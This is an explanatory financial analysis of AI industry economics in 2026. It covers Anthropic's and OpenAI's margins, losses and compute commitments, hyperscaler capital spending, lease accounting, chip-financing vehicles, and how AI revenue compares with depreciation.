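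In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and had revenue of $16.3 billion, a margin of 85 percent. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* in The Information has the same figure in its title. Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure and recognised $33.2 billion of revenue. Those totals would give a margin of 43 percent, but the $18.8 billion includes the computing for research and future models.

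The 85 percent is too high for some purposes because it excludes the cloud companies' commissions, which Anthropic records as a marketing cost. It's also unclear whether the $2.4 billion covers free users, so the 85 percent can't be compared with OpenAI's 33 percent for 2025, which does cover them.

Anthropic's margin has nonetheless improved. Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* puts it at −94 percent in 2024, meaning Anthropic spent $1.94 to supply each dollar of sales, and at 40 to 50 percent in 2025.

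### Anthropic's path to a small operating loss

Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to Parekh (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, more on “Mo' Money & Mo' Problems”*. In 2025 it lost $7.7 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. Fortune reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was telling investors it would break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI.

Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit only a few months later, because its revenue grew much faster than its computing costs. The company tracks the ratio of revenue to computing spending, which it calls compute efficiency. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that this ratio rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The table shows the inverse, which is the computing cost of each dollar of revenue.

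| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | about $3.0 billion | about $1.45 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $4.1 billion | about $0.87 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $9.1 billion | about $0.54 |

(The costs for the first and third quarters of 2026 assume that the $9.7 billion Kahn reported for research computing in the first half was in fact the total, including the $2.4 billion for serving customers. If the two amounts were separate, Anthropic would have spent $6.5 billion on computing in the first quarter, well above its revenue, but Tully describes that quarter's ratio as strongly positive. Research and future models would then have taken about $7.3 billion.)

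These figures allow a test similar to the one for GPT-5. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue minus the cost of serving customers was $13.9 billion. Its costs other than computing, including staff, marketing and commissions, came to about $7.3 billion, which left $6.6 billion. It spent no more than about $6 billion on all its computing in the second half of 2025. Anthropic's models therefore seem to have earned back the cost of the computing behind them within six months, which is consistent with Amodei's argument. But the test covers only one half-year, when demand for coding agents was growing extraordinarily fast.

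Rijo quotes two reasons from Anthropic's prospectus for the company's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Anthropic had rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under contracts lasting several years, and had recorded a $2.0 billion charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. It would have avoided the loss if the short-term computing had cost 12 percent less.

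Anthropic also publishes an adjusted result, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charge. According to Nolan, the adjusted margin was 19 percent in the second quarter and 15 percent in the third.

| 2026 | Operating result | Adjusted operating result |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | −$1.7 billion | about −$0.6 billion |
| Q2 | $1.0 billion | about $2.2 billion |
| Q3 | −$0.6 billion | about $2.5 billion |
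| Nine months | −$1.3 billion | about $4 billion |

Leaving out share pay is reasonable for judging whether a company will run out of money, since paying staff in shares uses no cash. It is less reasonable for judging whether the business makes a profit, because staff would otherwise want cash, and each new share reduces existing owners' stake in the company.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the nine months despite the operating loss, partly because share-based pay and the donation charge used no cash. In the first half, operations brought in $3.9 billion, which left about $3.45 billion of free cash flow after a small amount of spending on equipment. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion, according to Parekh.

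### How a small operating loss became a net loss of $104 billion

Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, for a total of $104 billion. Almost all of it came from the notes that convert into shares.

Suppose an investor lends a company $100 through a note that will convert into ten shares, each worth $10 at the time. If the shares rise to $20 before the note converts, the company owes the investor shares worth $200. Under the accounting treatment Anthropic uses, the company must record the extra $100 as a loss, although it has paid nothing. When the note converts, the debt disappears and the investor receives the ten shares. The existing owners bear the cost, because the company could have raised twice as much by selling the same shares later.

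In the first half of 2026, the notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's loss, and agreements to sell more notes accounted for another $8.8 billion. Parekh cites a calculation by The Information that excludes only the $72.4 billion, which leaves a loss of $8.4 billion, slightly more than in all of 2025. Excluding the $8.8 billion as well would give a profit of about $0.5 billion. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already, so charges of this size should stop once the conversion is formal.

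OpenAI has had the same problem on a smaller scale. About half of its $13.5 billion loss in the first half of 2025 reportedly came from revaluing investors' rights to convert their stakes.

### OpenAI's growing losses

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its loss also grew. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports these figures from documents that the *Wall Street Journal* saw.

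| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion | +$3.3 billion |
| Costs, adjusted | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion | +$4.1 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 | −$0.41 |

OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue fell because its revenue grew by a larger percentage than its costs. But it added $1.24 of costs for each extra dollar of revenue. If that continued, the loss per dollar would keep shrinking towards 24 cents, while the total loss would grow every quarter. Some of the added cost was for models that OpenAI has yet to sell, so its customers aren't necessarily unprofitable.

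OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*, 2026). Including it gives an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, compared with Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI lost more in that quarter than Anthropic has ever lost from operations, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). The companies' adjusted figures aren't quite comparable, since Anthropic also removes its donation charge. If Anthropic removed only share pay, as OpenAI does, its adjusted third-quarter profit would be about $0.5 billion instead of $2.5 billion.

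Cash burn, a company's cash spending minus its cash income, can also differ from its loss, since paying staff in shares uses no cash and a company pays for equipment up front. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), about 80 percent more than it had forecast. The adjusted losses for the second and third quarters equal $42 billion at an annual rate, so the two measures are close in this case.

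### OpenAI's cash forecasts to 2030

OpenAI's longer forecasts have also changed several times in 2026. Stan (2026) compares them in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. In May, OpenAI projected that it would burn about $305 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030. A July presentation lowered this to $278 billion, but raised forecast spending on computing over the same period to $856 billion, from the $600 billion OpenAI had given investors in February. The July figure also covers infrastructure, which may explain part of the increase.

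Stan explains that cash burn can fall while spending rises because partners finance much of the construction. If a partner pays $50 billion for a data centre and OpenAI rents it for ten years, OpenAI pays rent each year instead of $50 billion at the start. The forecast leaves out the rent due after 2030.

In its July presentation, OpenAI assumed revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, which requires growth of 77 percent a year. It now expects about $35 billion for 2026, close to the July figure, so the extra cash burn comes from higher spending rather than lower sales. If the July total included a burn of $25 billion for 2026, as the 80 percent overshoot implies, the extra $20 billion alone would bring that total back to nearly $300 billion.

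OpenAI forecasts that in 2027 it will triple its revenue to $105 billion and burn $40 billion, which implies cash spending of about $145 billion, up from $80 billion. To reach that revenue from a starting run rate of $50 billion, it would have to grow about 11 percent every month, ending 2027 at a run rate of around $175 billion. The run rate hardly grew in October and November. If OpenAI spent the $145 billion but took in only $70 billion, it would burn $75 billion, more than half of the $130 billion it reportedly holds.

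## What counts as capital spending on AI data centres

Because the labs rent most of their computing, estimates of what AI data centres cost usually start with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which report their capital spending every quarter. Together they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That total includes purchases that have little to do with AI, such as warehouse robots, and leaves out many data centres that other companies build and rent out.

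| | Q3 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Plan for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $45 billion | about +30% | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion |
| Together | over $210 billion | +84% | $720–740 billion |

(Microsoft's quarterly figures are what remains of Fitzgerald's totals after subtracting the other three companies.)

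By the end of September, the four companies had spent over $515 billion, so they would need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter to meet their plans. The next table shows how the yearly total has grown. The 2024 total is inferred from Fitzgerald's figures, and the approximate totals for other past years come from the companies' published accounts.

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies |
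|---|---|
| 2022 | about $150 billion |
| 2023 | about $150 billion |
| 2024 | about $250 billion |
| 2025 | about $410 billion |
| 2026 | $720–740 billion (planned) |

Capital spending was flat in the year after ChatGPT's release, partly because Amazon cut back on warehouses while Microsoft bought more computing. It has since risen by more than 60 percent a year, and plans for 2026 would raise it by almost 80 percent.

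### Why totals for 2026 run from $690 billion to nearly $1 trillion

| Total for 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $690 billion | The four companies and Oracle, on plans from early in the year |
| $720–740 billion | The four companies, on plans from October |
| About $760 billion | The four companies and Oracle, on analysts' forecasts |
| $790 billion | Technology infrastructure more broadly |
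| Nearly $1 trillion | AI chips and data centres worldwide, as an annual rate |

The lowest totals are mostly out of date. In January, the four companies' plans came to more than $640 billion. Adding about $50 billion for Oracle, which many analysts count as the fifth hyperscaler, gives about $690 billion. By October, the four had raised their plans above $690 billion, not counting Oracle.

The $790 billion is a forecast by Melissa Otto of S&P Global. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) compares it with $404 billion in 2025. Otto expects $1.2 trillion in 2027.

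The highest figure, $1 trillion, comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It is an annual rate that spending would approach during 2026, not a forecast of the year's total. The four companies' third-quarter spending is already $840 billion at an annual rate, so much of the gap between $730 billion and $1 trillion reflects how fast spending is growing. The rest comes from Oracle, neoclouds and companies in other countries.

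The hyperscalers' totals already include the data centres they build in Europe and Asia, so adding a figure for European data centres would count some of them twice. The totals leave out Chinese buyers such as Alibaba, but IDC put China at 8.7 percent of world spending on AI infrastructure in early 2026, which suggests the omission is modest.

### Buying a data centre and renting one

Companies also differ in how they count leases. If a data centre lease passes most of the building's value to the tenant, accountants call it a finance lease and treat it much like a purchase on credit. Any other long lease is an operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rent.

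| How the company gets the data centre | Capital spending in year 1 | In each of years 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys it | $100 | $0 |
| Finance lease, counted in full when it starts | $100 | $0 |
| Finance lease, counted as the company repays it | $10 | $10 |
| Operating lease | $0 | $0 |

(The table leaves out interest.)

Microsoft uses the method in the second row, and Meta uses the one in the third. Meta (2026) counts "principal payments on finance leases" as capital spending. If both companies signed the same finance lease, Microsoft would report ten times as much capital spending as Meta in the first year.

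Including finance leases makes a smaller difference for Amazon. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives its third-quarter spending as $75.9 billion, while Fitzgerald, who includes them, gives $78.7 billion.

Finance leases can also cause double counting. If a neocloud buys $100 of chips and Microsoft takes them on a finance lease, both companies report $100 of capital spending, so adding neoclouds' spending to the hyperscalers' would overstate the total. This probably affects real figures, because Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October after other companies were late delivering capacity to it.

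### How much of the spending is for AI

None of the four companies reports exactly how much of its capital spending goes on AI. Amazon's spending is the most mixed, as its $220 billion plan covers robots and satellites as well as data centres, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Its cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65 percent, of the $78.7 billion in capital spending in the third quarter, but AWS also rents out ordinary storage and servers.

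AI spending is also hard to separate from spending on ordinary cloud computing. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more ordinary computing, storage and networking. A coding agent may test a program on a standard server, so companies may buy servers without AI chips to support AI.

There are several ways to estimate the AI share, and each has a clear bias.

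- Counting only chips gives a low figure. Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to hyperscalers in its quarter to late October, equal to about 29 percent of the four companies' spending in the third quarter. This misses Google's own chips and all the buildings.
- Counting every data centre gives a high figure. Subtracting only Amazon's spending outside AWS leaves about $183 billion, or 87 percent of the total, but that includes ordinary cloud computing.
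- Comparing spending with its level before the boom gives a figure in between. If the four companies still spent $150 billion a year on everything else, as in 2022, the remaining $570 billion to $590 billion planned for 2026 would be for AI, or about 80 percent.

The 80 percent figure is the most plausible of the three, though it has errors in both directions. Some of the $150 billion already went on AI in 2022, and ordinary cloud computing has grown since. Alphabet's results support a high share. The company said the vast majority of its third-quarter spending was on technical infrastructure to support AI. About 65 percent of that infrastructure spending went on servers and networking, and 35 percent on data centres.

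### AI for customers and AI for the owner

Even an accurate total for AI equipment would include chips that earn nothing from AI sales. Epoch AI estimated who was using the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It measured chips in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used model, so a chip twice as powerful counts as two. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. Because companies need time to install new chips, Epoch AI assumed that 12 million to 16 million were running.

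| User, end of 2025 | Share of the AI computing in operation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 20–30% |
| Cloud companies running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers | up to about 5% |
| The AI labs inside Google and Meta | about 15% |
| Everyone else | half or more |

The remaining half serves smaller labs, companies that run freely available models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Epoch AI warns that these estimates are more tentative than its usual data. Epoch had good information about OpenAI, which disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, but had to guess how Google and Meta divided their chips.

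Comparing the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic with all AI capital spending is misleading. The two labs used only 15 to 20 percent of the computing, so much of the equipment was never meant to earn money from them. A fair comparison would either count only spending on the equipment that serves the labs or add the revenue and savings from the rest.

The labs' share of the world's computing is probably higher now. Epoch AI calculates that two labs with 20 percent of the total would double their share in two and a half years if their computing quadrupled every year while the world's tripled. Anthropic's quarterly bill for computing has roughly tripled since the end of 2025. But some of the new capacity came from a rival, xAI, which SpaceX now owns. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing in data centres that xAI built for itself.

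Meta is the hardest company to classify. It owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, Meta used about half of its AI computing to develop and run large models, and the other half for recommender systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see on Facebook and Instagram. These systems are AI, and Epoch AI notes that they use the same basic design as chatbots, but Meta does not sell them.

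Meta earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in third-quarter revenue from advertising, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). It released its first leading-edge model, Muse Wonder, to the public only in October. Meta told investors that its Muse models are very expensive to run, and that a tenfold improvement in efficiency would allow them to make a profit once they bring in enough revenue.

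Meta (2026) attributes the growth in its spending this year to both its AI lab and its "core business", but does not give the amount for each. Leaving Meta out lowers the four companies' planned total for 2026 from about $730 billion to about $590 billion. Counting half of Meta's spending, based on the 2025 estimate, gives $660 billion, but Meta has since moved computing towards its lab, so the share to count is probably more than half.

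### Chips and buildings that appear in nobody's total

Some AI equipment belongs to special-purpose vehicles, which are companies that exist only to own particular assets and owe the debt that paid for them. Lists of hyperscalers and neoclouds don't include these companies. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes one that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged to supply Anthropic with chips.

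1. The vehicle borrows about $35 billion from investors.
2. It buys TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.
3. It leases the chips to Anthropic for data centres that are reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.
4. Anthropic pays rent, which the vehicle uses to repay the investors.

Broadcom, a chip company that helps produce TPUs, guarantees $29 billion of the debt, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle still owed $20 billion, and the chips then sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would have to cover most or all of the missing $8 billion. Investors can therefore lend based on Broadcom's credit rather than Anthropic's.

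None of the $35 billion is capital spending by a hyperscaler. A company that makes chips for sale records them as inventory until it sells them, and Alphabet said inventory for TPU system sales had reduced its third-quarter cash flow. Anthropic records rent, and US accounting rules also require it to list a long lease as a liability once the lease starts, but the vehicle's debt stays in the vehicle's accounts.

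Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt in such vehicles at $71 billion. That appears to combine a first deal of $35 billion with a second of $36 billion that Forkast describes as preliminary, so only about half of the total was settled.

Meta uses a similar arrangement for buildings. It owns 20 percent of two data-centre projects, one due to open in Texas in 2028 and the other in Louisiana in 2029, and will rent both. Together they should cost $41 billion. Meta's share is $8.2 billion, and other investors will pay the remaining $32.8 billion, almost as much as Meta's total capital spending in the third quarter. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even Meta's 20 percent will appear in its reported capital spending.

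Long leases can also begin years after a company signs them. TeraWulf, which builds and rents out data centres, has agreed to a 20-year lease with Anthropic for a site in Kentucky with about 401 megawatts of capacity, which it will hand over in late 2027 and early 2028. Until then, Anthropic has a large obligation but no asset, and TeraWulf pays any building costs.

### Commitments to spend later

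A purchase commitment is a contract to buy or lease capacity in the future. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not started. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, gives the total as $1.08 trillion, with some payments due after 2031. The total is more than five times Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026.

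金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026) puts the combined commitments of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at over $3 trillion, including more than $800 billion at Meta. The article is a weak source because it is an automatically written summary, though its figure for Alphabet matches the company's own.

These amounts cover energy and rent as well as equipment. When Alphabet receives chips it has ordered for its own data centres, the commitment falls and capital spending rises by the same amount. Adding today's commitments to a forecast of capital spending for the next few years would therefore count those chips twice.

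Anthropic's commitments are the best documented among the labs. Anthropic put the total at $895.4 billion in the first amendment to its share prospectus and raised it to $900.9 billion in the second, on 10 November. Most of this is for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The payments are very uneven, as the figures for the next year and for the period to the end of 2030 show.

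| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $381 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

Half of the total is due before 2031. The first year's $70.7 billion is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion, and almost double its annualized spending on computing in that quarter. Anthropic would need sales of about 1.4 times its October run rate to cover the average payment between late 2027 and 2030, with nothing left for staff or other costs.

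Some commitments are more binding than others. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX runs until May 2029 and is worth $15 billion a year, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is binding at any time. The minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $276.2 billion by Sean's count, are much more binding.

### Why Anthropic's commitments and the hyperscalers' spending overlap

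Suppose Amazon buys the $100 server from the earlier example, which earns $40 of rent a year for five years, and Anthropic agrees to rent it for the full five years. The same server then appears in several published figures.

| Figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amazon's capital spending | $100 |
| Anthropic's purchase commitments | $200 |
| Amazon's backlog of contracted sales | $200 |

Adding the first two gives $300, although the companies have bought only one $100 server. Anthropic's commitment exceeds the server's price because the rent also covers Amazon's running costs and profit. AWS's third-quarter backlog of $578 billion consists of commitments like this one.

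At least $276.2 billion of Anthropic's commitments, about 31 percent, is mostly rent for equipment that Google, Amazon and Microsoft count in their capital spending, or will count once they buy it. The rest is harder to assign. Some is for chips in special-purpose vehicles or for buildings such as TeraWulf's, which are not in the hyperscalers' totals.

Analysts can avoid the overlap by counting each asset once, when its first long-term owner pays for it. The total then includes the vehicle's $35 billion of chips and the outside investors' $32.8 billion for Meta's buildings, in the years the money is spent. It excludes Anthropic's rental contracts, though they are still relevant to whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

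### How the companies pay for it

For most of the boom, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in after running costs. By autumn 2026, three of the four were spending more than that.

| | Capital spending | Operating cash flow | Spending as a share of cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Q3 2026 | $51.4 billion | about $42.3 billion | 121% |
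| Meta, Q3 2026 | $34.9 billion | about $32.8 billion | 106% |
| Amazon, twelve months to September | about $211 billion | $168.3 billion | 125% |

Amazon (2026) attributes most of the increase in its spending to AI. Over the same twelve months, the cash that the four companies together had left after capital spending fell to $62.4 billion, from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Most of the cash comes from older businesses such as advertising, retail and ordinary cloud computing. This is why the hyperscalers could build so much before AI customers paid for it, and why their spending is not evidence that those customers will pay.

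The companies raise the rest from investors. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). That $41.1 billion was far more than Alphabet needed for that quarter's building, since its cash shortfall was $9.1 billion. Meta plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to pay for future investment.

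The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to the Bank of England's November 2026 Financial Stability Report, which Reuters covered in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. That would equal about two fifths of the four companies' planned capital spending. Not all of the money pays for data centres, because companies also borrow to repay old debts and build up cash.

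Smaller companies depend much more on borrowing. CoreWeave had $3.66 billion of revenue in the third quarter and plans to borrow at least another $4 billion (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*). Its backlog of $132.5 billion equals about nine years of sales at that quarter's pace. Lenders to a company like this rely heavily on its customers keeping their contracts, so they are exposed to the labs even if they have never lent to a lab.

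The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread. For example, if Anthropic missed its rent, the lenders to its chip vehicle would turn to Broadcom, which otherwise has no duty to pay Anthropic's bills. Information about the deal is spread across the filings of Google, Broadcom, Apollo and Athene, an insurer that Apollo owns, and Broadcom's filing refers to Anthropic only as "a customer".

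## Comparing revenue with depreciation

Most of what the hyperscalers spend in 2026 will reduce their profits only in later years, as depreciation. Exponential View compared AI revenue with depreciation for the first quarter of 2026 and found that revenue was slightly higher. The result depends heavily on how long AI chips remain useful, which companies and their critics disagree about.

### How useful life changes the yearly cost

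Most companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount for every year of an asset's useful life. The table shows the yearly charge on $100 billion of servers.

| Useful life | Depreciation per year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $33.3 billion |
| 5 years | $20.0 billion |
| 6 years | $16.7 billion |
| 8 years | $12.5 billion |

The charges add up to the $100 billion price of the servers in every case, so a longer depreciation period only moves cost from earlier years to later ones. A company that chooses six years instead of three reports $16.7 billion more profit in each of the first three years and $16.7 billion less in each of the next three.

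Data-centre buildings last much longer than chips, so companies depreciate them more slowly, and land doesn't depreciate. Suppose $60 billion of the $100 billion goes on servers with a six-year life and $40 billion on buildings with a 14-year life. The yearly depreciation is then $10 billion for the servers and $2.9 billion for the buildings.

Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $266.5 billion of property and equipment in service and another $78.6 billion not yet in service, up from $50.6 billion a year earlier, according to its accounts on EdgarTools. Servers and network equipment make up about 60 percent of Alphabet's technical infrastructure. If the assets not yet in service have the same mix, that equipment alone will add about $8 billion a year to depreciation once it is in use.

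Chips can lose value while they wait for electricity. According to ARPU, manufacturers make chips in months, but new energy projects in the United States typically wait more than five years for a grid connection. ARPU gives the example of a $50,000 chip with an economic life of five years. If the chip spends its first year in a warehouse, its owner has four years left to recover the price and needs $12,500 a year from it instead of $10,000. The accounts show no depreciation for the year in the warehouse.

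### Exponential View's test

Exponential View assumed a six-year life for chips and other computing equipment and a 14-year life for buildings, according to Business Engineer. On those assumptions, depreciation was $21 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue had passed depreciation for the first time in the previous quarter. Azhar told Bloomberg News that companies shouldn't expect revenue to exceed depreciation by much at this stage, because a wide margin would suggest they were investing too little.

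The $25 billion of revenue in the test appears to be the part of AI revenue that reaches data-centre owners. Total AI revenue that quarter was about $30 billion. Business Engineer reports that 19 percent of the owners' revenue was left after subtracting depreciation, compared with 32 percent when depreciation is subtracted from all AI revenue. These percentages fit unrounded figures of about $20.5 billion for depreciation, $25.3 billion for the owners' revenue and $30.1 billion for the total.

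Business Engineer also reports that an eight-year life for chips would raise the owners' margin from 19 to 36 percent. This implies that computing equipment accounts for about $17 billion of the depreciation and buildings for about $3 billion. The table uses this split to show the effect of other useful lives.

| Useful life of computing equipment | Depreciation, Q1 2026 | Left from owners' revenue | Left from all AI revenue |
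|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | $16.2 billion | $9.1 billion | $13.9 billion |
| 6 years | $20.5 billion | $4.8 billion | $9.6 billion |
| 5 years | $23.9 billion | $1.4 billion | $6.2 billion |
| 4 years | $29.1 billion | −$3.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 3 years | $37.7 billion | −$12.4 billion | −$7.6 billion |

The owners' revenue covered depreciation only if the equipment lasts at least 4.7 years. Shortening the assumed life of all assets, including buildings, from six years to five would raise depreciation from the published $21 billion to about $25 billion and eliminate the owners' margin. The table still shows a margin of $1.4 billion because it applies the five-year life only to computing equipment.

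Exponential View seems to charge depreciation on idle and unfinished equipment as well as equipment in use, which would make its test stricter in this respect than the companies' own accounts. It expects AI depreciation of about $111 billion in 2026, on about $1 trillion of AI spending up to the end of that year, $535 billion of it in 2026. If all the equipment entered use on the day it was paid for, the assumed lives would give depreciation of about $101 billion. Construction time would lower that figure, so the estimate allows for little or no delay between payment and use.

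### Whose revenue, and which costs

The owners' margin matters more than the margin on all AI revenue, because application companies and labs keep part of what customers pay. The owners' share is uncertain. DeLong puts it at $22.5 billion, which would leave only about $2 billion after depreciation if the assets are depreciated over six years, and a shortfall if they are depreciated over five.

Some of the owners' revenue also comes from investors, because it includes the rent that labs pay for training capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI's adjusted costs exceeded its revenue by $10.1 billion. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 went on computing. If half of the shortfall did too, investors paid for about $5 billion of computing in three months, which is roughly the owners' whole margin in the previous quarter.

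The $4.8 billion that the owners had left after depreciation also has to cover electricity, repairs, staff and financing. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that electricity cost about 5.4 percent of the rental value of US computing in 2025. At that rate, the owners would pay about $1.4 billion for electricity on revenue of $25.3 billion. Financing could use up the rest. At 5 percent a year, $400 billion of capital costs $5 billion a quarter, and AI spending had probably reached about $600 billion by March. The test also leaves out the labs' research costs, except for the rent they pay to data-centre owners.

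To leave room for such costs, Exponential View also calculated the revenue at which depreciation would equal only half of the owners' income, which was $223 billion for 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, depreciation was 81 percent of their income. The target is demanding but not unusual, since the large cloud businesses had gross margins of 50 to 60 percent until about five years ago, as Azhar told Excess Returns.

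The result also depends on which equipment is counted as AI. Exponential View counts only spending above the trend from before the AI boom, which is $535 billion, or 63 percent, of the $848 billion it expects hyperscalers and neoclouds to spend in 2026. If AI's share were 80 percent, as it would be if ordinary spending had stayed near its 2022 level, depreciation would be about $26 billion a quarter and the owners would have fallen short. But some of the equipment runs recommender systems at Meta and other work that brings in no AI sales, so the test includes its cost but none of its benefit.

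Depreciation will keep rising because companies have only recently paid for most of the equipment. If it climbs steadily from $20.5 billion in the first quarter and totals $111 billion for the year, it will be about $35 billion in the fourth quarter. Revenue has grown faster. At the June study's growth rate of 35 percent a quarter, total AI revenue would be about $74 billion in the fourth quarter, and the owners' usual share would be about $62 billion.

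| | Q1 2026 | Q4 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $20.5 billion | $35 billion |
| Data-centre owners' revenue | $25.3 billion | $62 billion |
| Depreciation as a share of that revenue | 81% | 56% |

Azhar's October run rate of $345 billion implies even more revenue, $86 billion a quarter, though it may count more kinds of sales. The thin margin of early 2026 had therefore probably widened a great deal by the autumn. On these figures, the owners would have some money left after depreciation even if computing equipment were depreciated over four years, which was not the case in the first quarter.

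The charge will grow for years after that. Annual depreciation at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could exceed $430 billion within five years, according to forecasts from the data firm Visible Alpha reported by Calcalist. This figure covers all their assets, not only those for AI.

### Longer lives in the companies' accounts

Companies estimate useful lives themselves, and auditors check whether the estimates are reasonable. Most of the changes since 2022 have lengthened them.

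| Company | Change | From | Effect on first-year results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Servers and network equipment, 4 to 6 years | July 2022 | $3.7 billion more operating profit |
| Alphabet | Servers, 4 to 6 years; network equipment, 5 to 6 | January 2023 | $3.9 billion less depreciation |
| Amazon | Some servers and network equipment, 6 to 5 years | January 2025 | More depreciation |
| Meta | Most servers and network equipment, 5 to 5.5 years | January 2025 | $2.9 billion less depreciation |

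Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers last in the same month that Meta lengthened its own. Amazon attributed the change to faster technological development, particularly in AI, in a filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. It also wrote down the value of some equipment early, according to Behind the Balance Sheet. Meta's change added $2.59 billion to its 2025 net profit, or $1 per share, according to Hudson Labs. The changes brought the two estimates closer together, because Amazon started from six years and Meta from five.

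Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, still put the life of its chips, servers and network equipment at five to six years in his 2026 letter to shareholders, according to Fortune (2026). Meta has lengthened the assumed life of some non-AI servers to seven years, Calcalist reports. Among the neoclouds, CoreWeave assumes six years, while Nebius and Lambda assume four or five, according to SiliconANGLE.

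The largest change announced in 2026 is Microsoft's. Fortune (2026) reports that in July the company said it planned to depreciate its data-centre buildings over 25 years instead of 15. On $100 billion of buildings, that would cut yearly depreciation from $6.7 billion to $4 billion. Fortune adds that the change will reduce Microsoft's reported capital spending. This is probably because of how leases are classified. US companies commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75 percent of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so it may become an operating lease. Microsoft leaves operating leases out of capital spending, so the reported figure would fall even though the rent stayed the same.

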